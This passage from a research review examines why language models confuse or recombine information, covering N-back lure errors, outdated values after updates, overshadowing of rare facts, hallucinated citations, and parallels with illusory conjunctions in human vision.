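A model that answers with the wrong item may have attended to the wrong position, or attended to the right position and misused the information there. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, uses the N-back task from psychology to try to distinguish these possibilities. The model reads a series of letters and must say for each one whether it matches the letter *N* places earlier. With *N* = 2, the final "r" is a match in "k, r, t, r" but not in "r, k, t, r", where the earlier "r" is three places back. Psychologists call such a nearby repetition a lure.

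Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. With *N* = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches. On the precision account, which resembles the blurred positional index, this happens because attention cannot separate neighbouring places. On the interference account, attention finds the right letter but the content of other letters distorts the decision.

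Evidence from misses, in which the model fails to report a true match, supports the interference explanation. Gong measured attention in the most important heads and counted the target as located if it received at least as much attention as either neighbour. The target failed this test in only 16%, 7% and 8% of misses with *N* = 2, 3 and 4. In 41% to 57% of misses, the target passed but the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer. In another 27% to 43%, their output favoured the right answer, but it was lost in later layers. The test is lenient, because a target can receive more attention than its neighbours and still receive little overall.

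False alarms on lures show the opposite pattern, with a neighbouring item receiving more attention than the target in 91% to 96% of cases. Gong explains both results by saying that the heads attend to the item that matches the current letter, which is in the target position on a true match and in the lure position on a false alarm. This explanation also weakens the evidence from misses, because a matching letter can draw attention to the target without any precise information about position.

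The stronger evidence is that the models represent where the match was. A probe separated true matches from lures almost perfectly, with a median score of 1.00 for *N* = 2 and 0.98 for *N* = 3, where 0.5 is chance. The models' preferences scored 0.63 and 0.58 on the same comparison. The probe also identified 95% and 86% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches. Gong compared the probe with the strength of each model's preference, not just its final answer, so this result answers the objection about close runners-up.

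Gong then changed the models' activations and measured the effect on d′, which measures how well a model separates matches from non-matches. A model that reports a match for 69% of true matches and 31% of non-matches has a d′ of about 1.

| Change to the activations | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter information from every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
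| Remove random information instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter | −1.54 |

Removing the other letters' content helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and *N*. In Qwen2.5-14B with *N* = 3, it raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38. Sharpening attention barely helped, and when Gong changed every head at once, sharper attention was the best setting in only 2 of 30 cases.

Gong takes this as evidence for interference, but removing the other letters would help on either account. It leaves the target as the only letter at full strength, which effectively marks it as the relevant one. A model that had attended to the wrong place would also improve, because the neighbours would contain less to mistake for a match. The change also applies at every layer, so it can alter both where the model attends and what it retrieves there. The small effect of sharpening is better evidence against simple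 imprecision.

N-back also differs from attribute binding. The model has to connect a letter with a place in a series and then give a yes-or-no answer, so no entity has an attribute. A lure error resembles a binding error if each place counts as an entity and its letter as an attribute, but Gong did not test whether the same heads or the same failure occur when a model matches cities to people. Small two-layer networks that Gong trained only on N-back did not get worse as *N* grew, so the models' limits are not due to a general inability of transformers to do the task.

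### When an attribute changes

An attribute's value often changes during a conversation. If a user switches from a gluten-free to a Mediterranean diet, a model that still answers "gluten-free" has used an outdated value. As with binding errors, the model must choose between competing values in the prompt, but this is not a binding error in the sense used here, because the old value did belong to the right entity. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the right value remains readable when the model chooses the wrong one.

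Updates to the variables' values caused the errors. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect on long prompts without updates, and when updates made it fail, 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. In dialogues about food, music and learning preferences, repeating an old value near the question raised the rate of old-value answers to between 76% and 95%. Models also sometimes answered with another variable's value, such as a diet when asked about music, which is closer to a binding error.

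When the models answered with an old value, a probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. When they answered with another variable's value, the averages were 86.5% and 86.3%. Probes trained on randomly reassigned labels gave 3.2% to 6.4%, but that control does not rule out a probe that only detects which values are present. This is unlikely, at least for the old-value errors, because those prompts contain at least one old value as well as the current one, and such a probe could not average more than about 50%. Asking about a different variable in the same dialogue would test this more directly.

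Guo and colleagues attribute the failures to attention. Attention weights are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so if the current value scores 2 points higher than each old value, it gets *e*², or about 7.4, times as much attention as each of them. Its share of the attention that goes to the variable's values is 7.4/8.4 = 88% with one old value, but falls to 7.4/15.4 = 48% with eight, although its score has not changed. The old values can therefore outweigh the current one together. This does not fully explain the errors, because each old value gets only 6.5%, and a model that picked the value with the most attention would still be right.

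Measurements in Qwen2.5-7B fit the explanation. The share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In a simpler test, replacing the attention keys of old values with keys from a successful run closed 49% of the score gap between failed and successful runs, while replacing the current value's keys widened it. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the difference in attention was 1.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the probe results were almost the same as in Qwen.

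The researchers then redirected attention from old values to the current one. For comparison, they added a reminder of the current value to the prompt. In both cases, a program identified the current value. The strength of the redirection adapted to each prompt in the first five models and was fixed in the last two.

| Model | Accuracy before | With redirected attention | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
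| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

Redirecting attention corrected 395 of Llama-3.1-8B's 467 old-value errors, even though the model's attention had not clearly differed between failures and successes, so a successful repair does not show what caused the error. In Qwen2.5-14B, redirection corrected only 13 of 491 errors, while the reminder corrected nearly all of them. Reminders also worked less well in the Llama models than Karim and colleagues' results might suggest.

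Ravulapalli and colleagues found little sign that Pythia-1.4B retained updated pairs when it made errors, although a probe had recovered most of the fixed pairs on errors in the same model. Their probe was right on 30.7% of errors when a later instruction replaced a noun's action word, and on 28.4% when a pairing held only within part of the prompt. They describe both figures as near the baseline for those versions of the task. Stating the replacement rule in the prompt did not improve the model's accuracy, which was 22.1% with the rule and 24.9% without it.

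The two studies used different models for their main tests, and Guo and colleagues' dialogues stated each new preference in ordinary language. Either difference could explain the conflict. How models track changes may also matter. Tang and colleagues found no complete record of the boxes' contents at the last token in either CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B. If models work out the current state only when a question requires it, a failed update may leave no correct pair for a probe to detect.

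Errors after updates also occur in commercial models. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses reached the length limit before finishing. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the final state, so they failed at working out the state from the log. The researchers could not probe these models, so it is unclear whether the models ever represented the correct state when they answered wrongly.

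## The view that recombined facts come from competition in stored knowledge

A model can also mix up parts of different facts when the prompt contains no facts, for instance by crediting one scientist with another's prize. According to the fourth account, facts learned in training compete during recall, and a strong but wrong association can override the correct one. The resulting errors are recombination errors but not binding errors.

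Academic references are a good example. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique, and it named one that does not exist. Some of the authors, the start of the title and the journal were recombined from different real publications, while the rest of the title and the page numbers were fabricated. In a larger test, Niimi requested 100 references on 20 topics in computer science. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

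### How a model recalls a fact

Suppose a model has to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of". At the last token of "Colosseum", early MLP blocks add what the model has stored about the building, such as "Rome" and "Italy". This step, called subject enrichment, happens before the model processes the relation, "country". Attention then carries a signal for the relation to the last token of the prompt, where later attention heads extract the matching attribute, "Italy", from the enriched subject and raise its score.

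Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the extraction step is less selective than this outline suggests. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each attention head and MLP block in Pythia-2.8B adds to the score of each possible answer. They also split each head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

Some attention heads, called subject heads, read mainly from the subject and raise the scores of its attributes whatever the question is. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads read mainly from the relation and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP blocks at the last token also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. The correct answer usually scores highest because it is the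 one that both the subject and the relation support.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the contributions add up when a model has to say where Marie Curie was born.

| Candidate | From "Marie Curie" | From "was born in the city of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Paris | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| physics | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| London | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Neither the subject nor the relation alone is enough to select Warsaw. The subject supports "physics" as strongly as "Warsaw", and the relation supports London most, because it is a common birthplace. Together they favour Warsaw, but only by half a point over Paris, where Curie worked. If the subject's support for Warsaw fell from 4 to 3, Paris would score higher, by 5.5 to 5, and the model would give Curie's place of work as her birthplace.

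A different error occurs if the model has only weak associations with the person. If every value in the subject column is cut to a quarter, London scores 3.5, Paris 3.25 and Warsaw 3. The model then answers London, which is the birthplace of other people.

Chughtai and colleagues did not study such errors. They used a small, handwritten set of prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. But they found that other attributes of the subject and other answers of the right type often scored highly too, so the wrong candidates in the example are realistic. The two sources may be less separate in larger models, where the relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject.

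### Storing a subject as the sum of its attributes

Subject enrichment puts many attributes in one place, and the model then has to select one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, developed a theory of how this storage might work and what happens when space runs short. In their theory, the vector for a subject is a sum of its attributes:

vector(*s*) = *T*(1)*a*(1, *s*) + *T*(2)*a*(2, *s*) + … + *T*(*R*)*a*(*R*, *s*)

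Here *a*(*r*, *s*) represents the subject's attribute for a relation *r*, such as birthplace, and *T*(*r*) puts it in the part of the vector reserved for that relation. An MLP block lets through only the part for the relation in the question.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the vectors need a number of dimensions proportional to *R* log *N* for *N* subjects and *R* relations, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions. The alternative, storing the facts in the network's weights like a lookup table, requires parameters in proportion to the number of facts.

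To test whether training produces this kind of storage, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the models learned all 65,536 facts using 128-dimensional vectors. When the researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values and trained the rest of the network, the models needed 512 dimensions.

They then froze a trained network, made up new facts and calculated the subject vectors that would encode them. The network answered many questions about the new facts. Its MLP block must therefore have learned a general way to select attributes, because it could not have stored facts that did not exist during training.

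If the vector has too few dimensions, its parts overlap and the selector returns a mixture. The theory predicts two kinds of error. The model may give the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, or it may give an attribute that belongs to a nearby subject or whose vector is close to the right answer's. Ravfogel and colleagues classified every error in models with 16 relations. The last three columns of the table give shares of the errors. "Nearby" and "similar" mean among the ten closest vectors.

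| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Same subject, wrong relation | Nearby subject's attribute | Similar attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Trained | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Trained | 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Fixed | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Fixed | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
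| Random guessing | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

With 24 to 48 dimensions, 84% to 89% of errors belonged to the families the theory predicts, which means the models were mixing attributes. At 48 dimensions, they gave 36% of the probability to the right attribute and 34% to the same subject's other attributes. When they were wrong, the right attribute had a median rank of third out of 4,096. Models with fixed subject vectors made far fewer errors of this kind at similar accuracy, so the pattern depends on how the model stores the facts.

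Only about 3% of errors came from confusing two subjects, as when one scientist is credited with another's prize, though that is more than ten times the rate expected from guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues compare their results to a model that confuses one capital city with another. But giving France's capital as Germany's uses either another subject's attribute or a similar attribute, and those two kinds of error together made up only about 5% of the total.

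Cross-subject errors may be more common with real facts, for two reasons that the experiment did not test. First, any item in the experiment could be the answer to any question, so a subject's 15 other attributes were all possible answers. In ordinary language, "physics" can't answer a question about a birthplace, so there are fewer of the subject's own attributes to confuse. Second, two physicists have more in common than two randomly generated subjects, so their vectors should lie closer together.

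The researchers found some signs of similar storage in pretrained models. They trained probes to predict an attribute from the activations at the last token of a subject's name. On a benchmark of Wikipedia facts, the probes correctly picked the attribute's first token from the whole vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time in three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the relation's most common answer. This shows that many attributes can be read from the subject's activations, but not that the models use a selector or make the predicted errors when it fails.

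### Overshadowing

Each fact in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments was equally important, but real training text repeats some facts thousands of times and barely mentions others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argue that this imbalance leads models to merge true statements into false ones even when the training text contains no errors. "Hallucination" is the field's usual term for a false or unfounded output.

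*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a "famous singer in North Korea". The paper's explanation is that "North Korea" overshadows "singer". Most of the prompt also fits statements about the country's leader, and the model answers as though "singer" were not there.

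To measure this, let *X* be the wording that two prompts share, *x*(*a*) the words that identify the more frequent fact, and *x*(*b*) the words that identify the rarer one. If *Y*(*a*) is the answer to the frequent prompt, then

RR = *p*(*Y*(*a*) | *X*, *x*(*a*))

HR = *p*(*Y*(*a*) | *X*, *x*(*b*))

*R* = HR / RR.

The recall rate (RR) is how often the model gives the frequent answer when that answer is correct, and the hallucination rate (HR) is how often it gives the same answer when that answer is wrong. The relative hallucination rate, *R*, is HR divided by RR. For example, a model that answers "Kim Jong Un" to 90% of prompts about the leader and 45% of prompts about a singer has an *R* of 0.5. An *R* of 1 means that the words distinguishing the singer from the leader made no difference to how often the model gave that answer. *R* does not count other wrong answers about the singer.

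Training encourages this behaviour because it rewards predictions that match the frequencies in the text. *PretrainRL* (2026) argues that when one fact is far more common than another with the same relation, a model can learn mainly the common one as a shortcut. A model that ignored the distinguishing words would best fit the training text by giving the frequent answer a probability of *m*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of frequent and rare examples. That is 91% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 99% at 100 to 1.

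In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance by training existing models further on made-up facts. One task asked for the dates of invented events. The table shows the relative hallucination rate at four ratios of frequent to rare examples.

| Model | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 59.4% |
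| GPT-J-6B | 24.0% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 23.1% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

These increases are too large to come only from the frequent answer becoming a better guess. If a model ignored the distinguishing words half the time and otherwise answered correctly, increasing the imbalance from 10:1 to 100:1 would raise *R* only from 48% to 50%. In Llama-2-7B, *R* rose by almost 25 percentage points. Imbalance must therefore also make the model ignore the distinguishing words more often, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that models over-generalise from frequent facts.

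For the 2025 study, the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which let them control the data precisely. They found that *R* rises in proportion to the logarithm of three quantities:

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P* / *P*c)

*R*(*L*) = β log(*L* / *L*c)

*R*(*S*) = γ log(*S* / *S*c)

*P* is the ratio *m*/*n*, *S* is the number of model parameters, and *L* is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has six shared tokens and one distinguishing token, so *L* is 7. The other symbols on the right are constants fitted to the data. The law is log-linear, so each tenfold increase in one of the quantities adds a fixed amount to *R*. When Zhang and colleagues used it to predict hallucination rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language, the predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate.

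The law can hold only over a limited range, because *R* can't keep rising once the model ignores the distinguishing words completely. In the 2024 study's tests with random sequences, Llama-2-7B reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1. Pythia-1B's rates at the four ratios were 38.9%, 80.3%, 94.7% and 99.5%. A straight line between the first and last on a logarithmic scale would put the middle two at about 63% and 81%. The researchers also derive a mathematical limit on how badly a model generalises on frequent facts, which becomes tighter with more examples and longer shared wording. The limit agrees with the direction of the trends but does not explain why they should be logarithmic.

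Stored associations can also override information in the prompt. When asked a short question about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly answered that the cat had a 0% chance of being alive. It answered 50% when the question described the box at greater length, as in the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

### Reducing overshadowing without retraining

If overshadowing suppresses the right answer without erasing it, changing how the model chooses its next word might be enough to recover it. Zhang and colleagues' method, CoDA, removes words from the prompt in turn and looks for one whose removal hardly changes the predictions. It then favours answers that depend on that word by calculating, for each candidate *y*,

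score(*y*) = log *p*(*y* | full prompt) − log *p*(*y* | prompt without the word).

For example, suppose the model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 50% and a real singer 10% with the full prompt about North Korea, and 60% and 1% when "singer" is removed. Using natural logarithms, Kim Jong Un scores log(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 and the singer log(0.1/0.01) = 2.3, so the method chooses the singer. The method considers only candidates with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability, to exclude very unlikely words.

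The researchers compared CoDA with ordinary decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The figures are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

| Test | Llama-2-7B-chat | With CoDA | Mistral-7B | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with changed endings | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Passages that contradict stored facts | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
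| Overshadowed dates | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Overshadowed random sequences | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The gains of 11 to 28 percentage points are good evidence that the models often had the right answer available, since the method adds no knowledge. However, the first two tests measure whether a model follows a prompt that conflicts with its memory, so only the last two measure competition between facts learned in training. CoDA also became less effective as the imbalance or the length of the shared wording increased, and most scores remain low.

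### Model size and recall

Zhang and colleagues report more overshadowing of rare facts in larger models, but much of this trend comes from comparing different model families. In the 2024 tests with random sequences, the average hallucination rate rose from 77.3% in Pythia-160M to 82.1% in Pythia-2.8B, while Phi-2, which is the same size as the larger Pythia model, averaged 88.7%. Changing families at the same size made more difference than a 17-fold increase in size within one family. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the smallest Pythia model had a higher rate than the largest, 95.8% against 92.7%. The 2025 law for model size also combines several families.

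Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found that recall improves with size. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked the details of each reference, and a language model judged its relevance. Combining the two gave a quality score between 0 and 1. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

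quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *B* + 0.46 log₁₀ *T* − 5.19)

where *B* is the number of parameters in billions, *T* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For a topic with 10,000 publications, the equation predicts a score of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. With a million publications, the scores are 0.25 and 0.81. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation.

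Smith and colleagues suggest that models store facts in overlapping directions, so that each fact adds noise when the model retrieves another. Frequent mentions strengthen a fact's signal, and a larger model has more room and so less noise. Ravfogel and colleagues' models made fewer errors with more dimensions, which fits this explanation. Smith and colleagues also found that the types of error changed with model size. The smallest models often filled in a template, and one repeated the same political science book with different years. Mid-sized models more often named a real paper but got some of its details wrong.

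The two measures don't have to conflict. In this invented example, two models answer questions about rare facts.

| Answer | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 50% |
| The frequent fact's answer | 30% | 45% |
| Something else | 50% | 5% |

If both models recall the frequent facts 90% of the time, *R* rises from 0.33 to 0.50 even though the larger model recalls more of the rare facts. The tasks also differ, since Smith and colleagues let models choose which papers to name, so a model could pick those it remembered best, while Zhang and colleagues tested specific rare facts.

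This cannot reconcile the most extreme results. When *R* is close to 100% and the model recalls the frequent facts reliably, it must be getting almost all the rare ones wrong, so greater size cannot be helping. But those results come from heavily imbalanced random sequences, and Zhang and colleagues' evidence on the effect of size within a single model family is weak. Smith and colleagues saw improvement with size within each of four families, but their study is observational, and larger models may differ in other ways too.

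Part of the improvement seems to come from storing more facts rather than retrieving them better. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original article text leading up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Larger models stored more facts but did not necessarily recall them better.

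In these leading models, the gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points for storage but often more than 25 points for recall. The recall test was stricter, and two of its four questions reversed the fact, which made them harder because models that learn "A is B" often fail to answer "B is A" (the reversal curse). Still, when models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. These results fit the idea that frequent facts suppress rare ones, but a weak link between the question and the rare fact would have the same effect without any competing fact.

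### Competition from similar facts

A fact may also be hard to recall because many others resemble it. In *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) argue that any memory that organises information by meaning is vulnerable to interference. They report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on factual questions falls from 1.000 to 0.113 as the density of similar facts in its training data increases.

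For this test, the researchers sorted 14,267 questions from PopQA, an existing dataset, by how many of 20,000 sampled Wikipedia sentences resembled each question. They did not change the density of facts or train any models.

| Similar sentences in the sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 1.000 |
| 50–200 | 0.257 |
| 200–500 | 0.170 |
| More than 1,000 | 0.113 |

The questions in different rows may therefore also differ in subject, relation or difficulty. Most of the fall in accuracy is between the first two rows, and the researchers do not give the number of questions in each row. The first row may contain very few, since its accuracy is 100% and the next row's is 25.7%. Excluding the first row, accuracy falls from 25.7% to 11.3%. The count is also a rough guide to what the model learned, because it comes from a small sample of Wikipedia and includes any sentence above a fairly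 low similarity threshold.

Ray Barman and colleagues classify 69% of the model's responses as wrong answers from the right category. Competition could produce such answers, but so could guessing. In the Curie example, a model with no information about the subject would still name a city.

The result also seems to contradict Smith and colleagues, who found better recall on topics with more publications. Those topics presumably have more similar sentences too. One possible explanation is that repeating a fact makes it easier to recall, while adding different facts that resemble it makes it harder. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their publication count combines repeated facts with similar ones, and the count of similar sentences also combines them.

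Niimi's references suggest that both matter. Among the papers that existed, the accuracy of the details GPT-4.1 gave had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. Yet GPT-4.1 sometimes merged even highly cited papers when their titles and authors overlapped. Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, where stored patterns can interfere and create a false memory. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes the same effect in a related kind of network, which can settle into a state that resembles a meaningful combination of stored facts but matches none of them. The comparison remains an analogy, because Niimi could observe GPT-4.1's answers but not how it stores or retrieves papers.

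## How far the errors resemble illusory conjunctions in people

People also mistakenly combine features of different objects, and psychologists have argued for more than forty years about why. If people and models make these errors under the same conditions, that would support Frankland and colleagues' idea that any system built from reusable parts is prone to them. Psychologists and researchers who study models both have to separate real misbinding from guesses and other mistakes.

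### Feature integration theory

Most research on these errors starts from *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980). In this theory, the visual system first registers simple features, such as colours and orientations, separately and across the whole scene at once. Combining them takes attention, which moves from one location to the next and joins the features at each location into one object. Features outside the focus of attention may combine at random, which can produce an illusory conjunction. Treisman and Gelade add that expectations limit such errors, so people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky.

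If the theory is right, people should spot a single feature almost immediately but have to check objects one by one to find a combination of features. Treisman and Gelade tested this with six people, who searched displays of up to 30 letters. Apart from the target, the letters were brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition, the target was a green T, which shares its shape with half of the other letters and its colour with the rest. In the other, the target was either a blue letter or an S, so one feature was enough to identify it.

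The time to find a green T rose steadily with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested people checked one letter about every 60 milliseconds. Each extra letter added 0.43 times as much time when the target was present as when it was absent, which is roughly what should happen if people stop as soon as they find it. When people searched for a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only 3.1 milliseconds if the target was present, far less than the 60 milliseconds or so it would take to check each one.

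### Producing the errors in the laboratory

Slow search shows that combinations take more work, but it doesn't show that people get them wrong. In 1982, Treisman and Schmidt set out to produce such errors. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes one of their experiments, in which four coloured shapes appeared briefly between two black digits. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, large or small, and filled or hollow. A cue then marked where one of the shapes had been. Participants first reported the digits, which they had been told to prioritise, and then described the marked shape.

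Treisman and Schmidt compared conjunction errors, in which the participant named a feature of one of the other shapes, with feature errors, in which the participant named a feature that was nowhere in the display. Conjunction errors were more frequent than feature errors when participants had to report the digits, but the difference disappeared without the digit task.

Henderson and McClelland's own experiments show how to correct for guessing. Participants saw two digits and two coloured letters, one of which was always an O, and had to name the other letter and its colour. There were four possible colours. Someone who guessed would name the right colour a quarter of the time, the O's colour a quarter of the time, and an absent colour half of the time. If *C* is the share of trials on which people named the O's colour and *A* the share on which they named an absent one, then

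rate of illusory conjunctions = *C* − *A*/2.

With invented values of 9% for *C* and 4% for *A*, the rate is 7%. This is the same correction as the guessing baseline for language models, applied to two items and four options. The rate can understate how often binding fails, because a person who saw both colours but did not know which letter each belonged to would still pick the right one half of the time. An excess of 7% could therefore mean that binding failed on 14% of trials.

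The effect of the digit task has been harder to interpret. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, point out that the conditions Treisman and Schmidt compared differed not only in attention but also in how long the display lasted, how certain people were of the target's location and how soon they gave their report. The errors might therefore arise in memory, while people are busy reporting the digits.

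Henderson and McClelland tested these possibilities separately. When the digits stayed on the screen but participants could ignore them, illusory conjunctions disappeared. They also disappeared when participants always reported the letter first, but that order could have made the digits seem less important. In another experiment, 20 participants were told only after the display which to report first, and on 80% of trials it was the digits. Illusory conjunctions were less common on the letter-first trials but did not disappear, so fading memory cannot be the whole explanation.

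The errors depended on where the target was and hardly at all on where the O was. This doesn't fit the original theory well, because if features mix within the region that attention covers, both letters should have to be inside it. Errors were most common when the target lay just inside one of the digits, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. With letters in the same two places, switching which of them was the target lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and raised the rate of illusory conjunctions by 3.1 points. Henderson and McClelland suggest that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" in which a letter's own colour fails to attach to it, and a colour from elsewhere can take its place. They think people can normally bind the features of a few objects at once, but that binding fails when items are too close together or attention is elsewhere.

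### Damage to the parietal lobes

In 1995, Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman described a striking case of misbinding in a patient known as R.M. Two strokes had damaged the parietal lobes on both sides of his brain, which help to represent where things are. According to *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, a UC Davis statement, he might report a yellow X after seeing a red X and a yellow O. He also described colours as "floating off to one side". Healthy people usually make such errors only when the display is brief, but R.M. made them even after looking at two letters for up to ten seconds, as Reynolds and Desimone (1999) note in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*.

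The researchers concluded that seeing an object properly depends on knowing where its features are. *Attention and Feature Integration* (Cohen and Rafal, 1991) had earlier described a patient with parietal damage who made many more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite the injury when a digit task held her attention in the centre. She made far fewer of these errors without the digit task. Both cases fit feature integration theory, but they don't prove that healthy people bind one object at a time. Henderson and McClelland report that a computer model processing several objects at once can also reproduce the effects of such damage.

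Reynolds and Desimone offer an explanation at the level of single neurons. At later stages of visual processing, a neuron responds to a larger part of the scene, so several objects can fall within its range. Its response to two objects is a weighted average of its responses to each alone. Suppose a neuron fires 60 times a second for a vertical bar and 10 times for a horizontal one. With both in view, it might fire 35 times a second, and that rate is not enough to determine which bar is where. When a monkey attends to one of the objects, the neuron responds almost as though the other were absent. If colour and shape neurons both do this, their responses correspond to the same object.

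This weighted average resembles the one an attention head in a transformer computes, but only in its arithmetic, because any system that averages its inputs needs a way to favour the relevant one.

### Uncertain locations and wrong choices

Treisman and Schmidt reported that the distance between two items had little effect on how often people combined their features, which fits the idea that features float free of their locations. Later studies often found that distance did matter. In *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, Ashby, Prinzmetal and colleagues (1996) proposed a simpler model in which people detect the features correctly but are unsure where they are, so a colour can seem to belong to the wrong shape. This model fitted the results of two new experiments better than a model derived from feature integration theory.

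A simplified version shows why distance matters. Suppose a red T and a green O stand side by side, and the apparent position of each colour varies around its true position with a standard deviation of one unit. The viewer gives the left-hand colour to the left-hand letter. If the true distance between the letters is *d*, the colours appear in the wrong order with probability

*P*(swap) = Φ(−*d*/√2),

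where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 24% when the letters are one unit apart, 8% at two units and less than 2% at three. If colours combined with letters at random, the probability would be 50% at every distance.

Other findings are also consistent with errors arising from uncertainty about location. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* describes errors as likely to come from nearby items when attention is too imprecise to isolate a single object. *The Function and Fallibility of Feature Integration*, a conference poster, covers evidence that people tend to locate an illusory object midway between the two real ones. But location uncertainty doesn't explain everything. Henderson and McClelland argue that errors between close neighbours come from crowding, in which items interfere with each other when the gap between them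 is less than roughly half their distance from the centre of gaze. These errors occur without a second task and even when the letters stay visible for 15 seconds. Errors between distant items usually require a brief display and a competing task, and they can join items on opposite sides of the visual field.

Ashby and colleagues also call the traditional way of detecting illusory conjunctions fundamentally flawed. One reason, according to the summary of a related research grant on Grantome, is that many of the methods do not distinguish failing to register a feature from failing to bind it. For example, someone who noticed green somewhere in the display but missed the red might answer "green" when asked about the T. This would count towards the excess over guessing, although the person noticed only one colour and so could not have mixed up two.

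Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, makes a more radical objection. Someone who reports a green T may have mistaken the green O for a T and correctly reported its colour, in which case no features were wrongly combined. Donk changed the task so that the two explanations predicted different results, and found no evidence of imperfect binding between colour and identity in four experiments. Two more experiments, with the usual kind of task, suggested that this confusion could also produce the pattern other researchers had attributed to misbinding.

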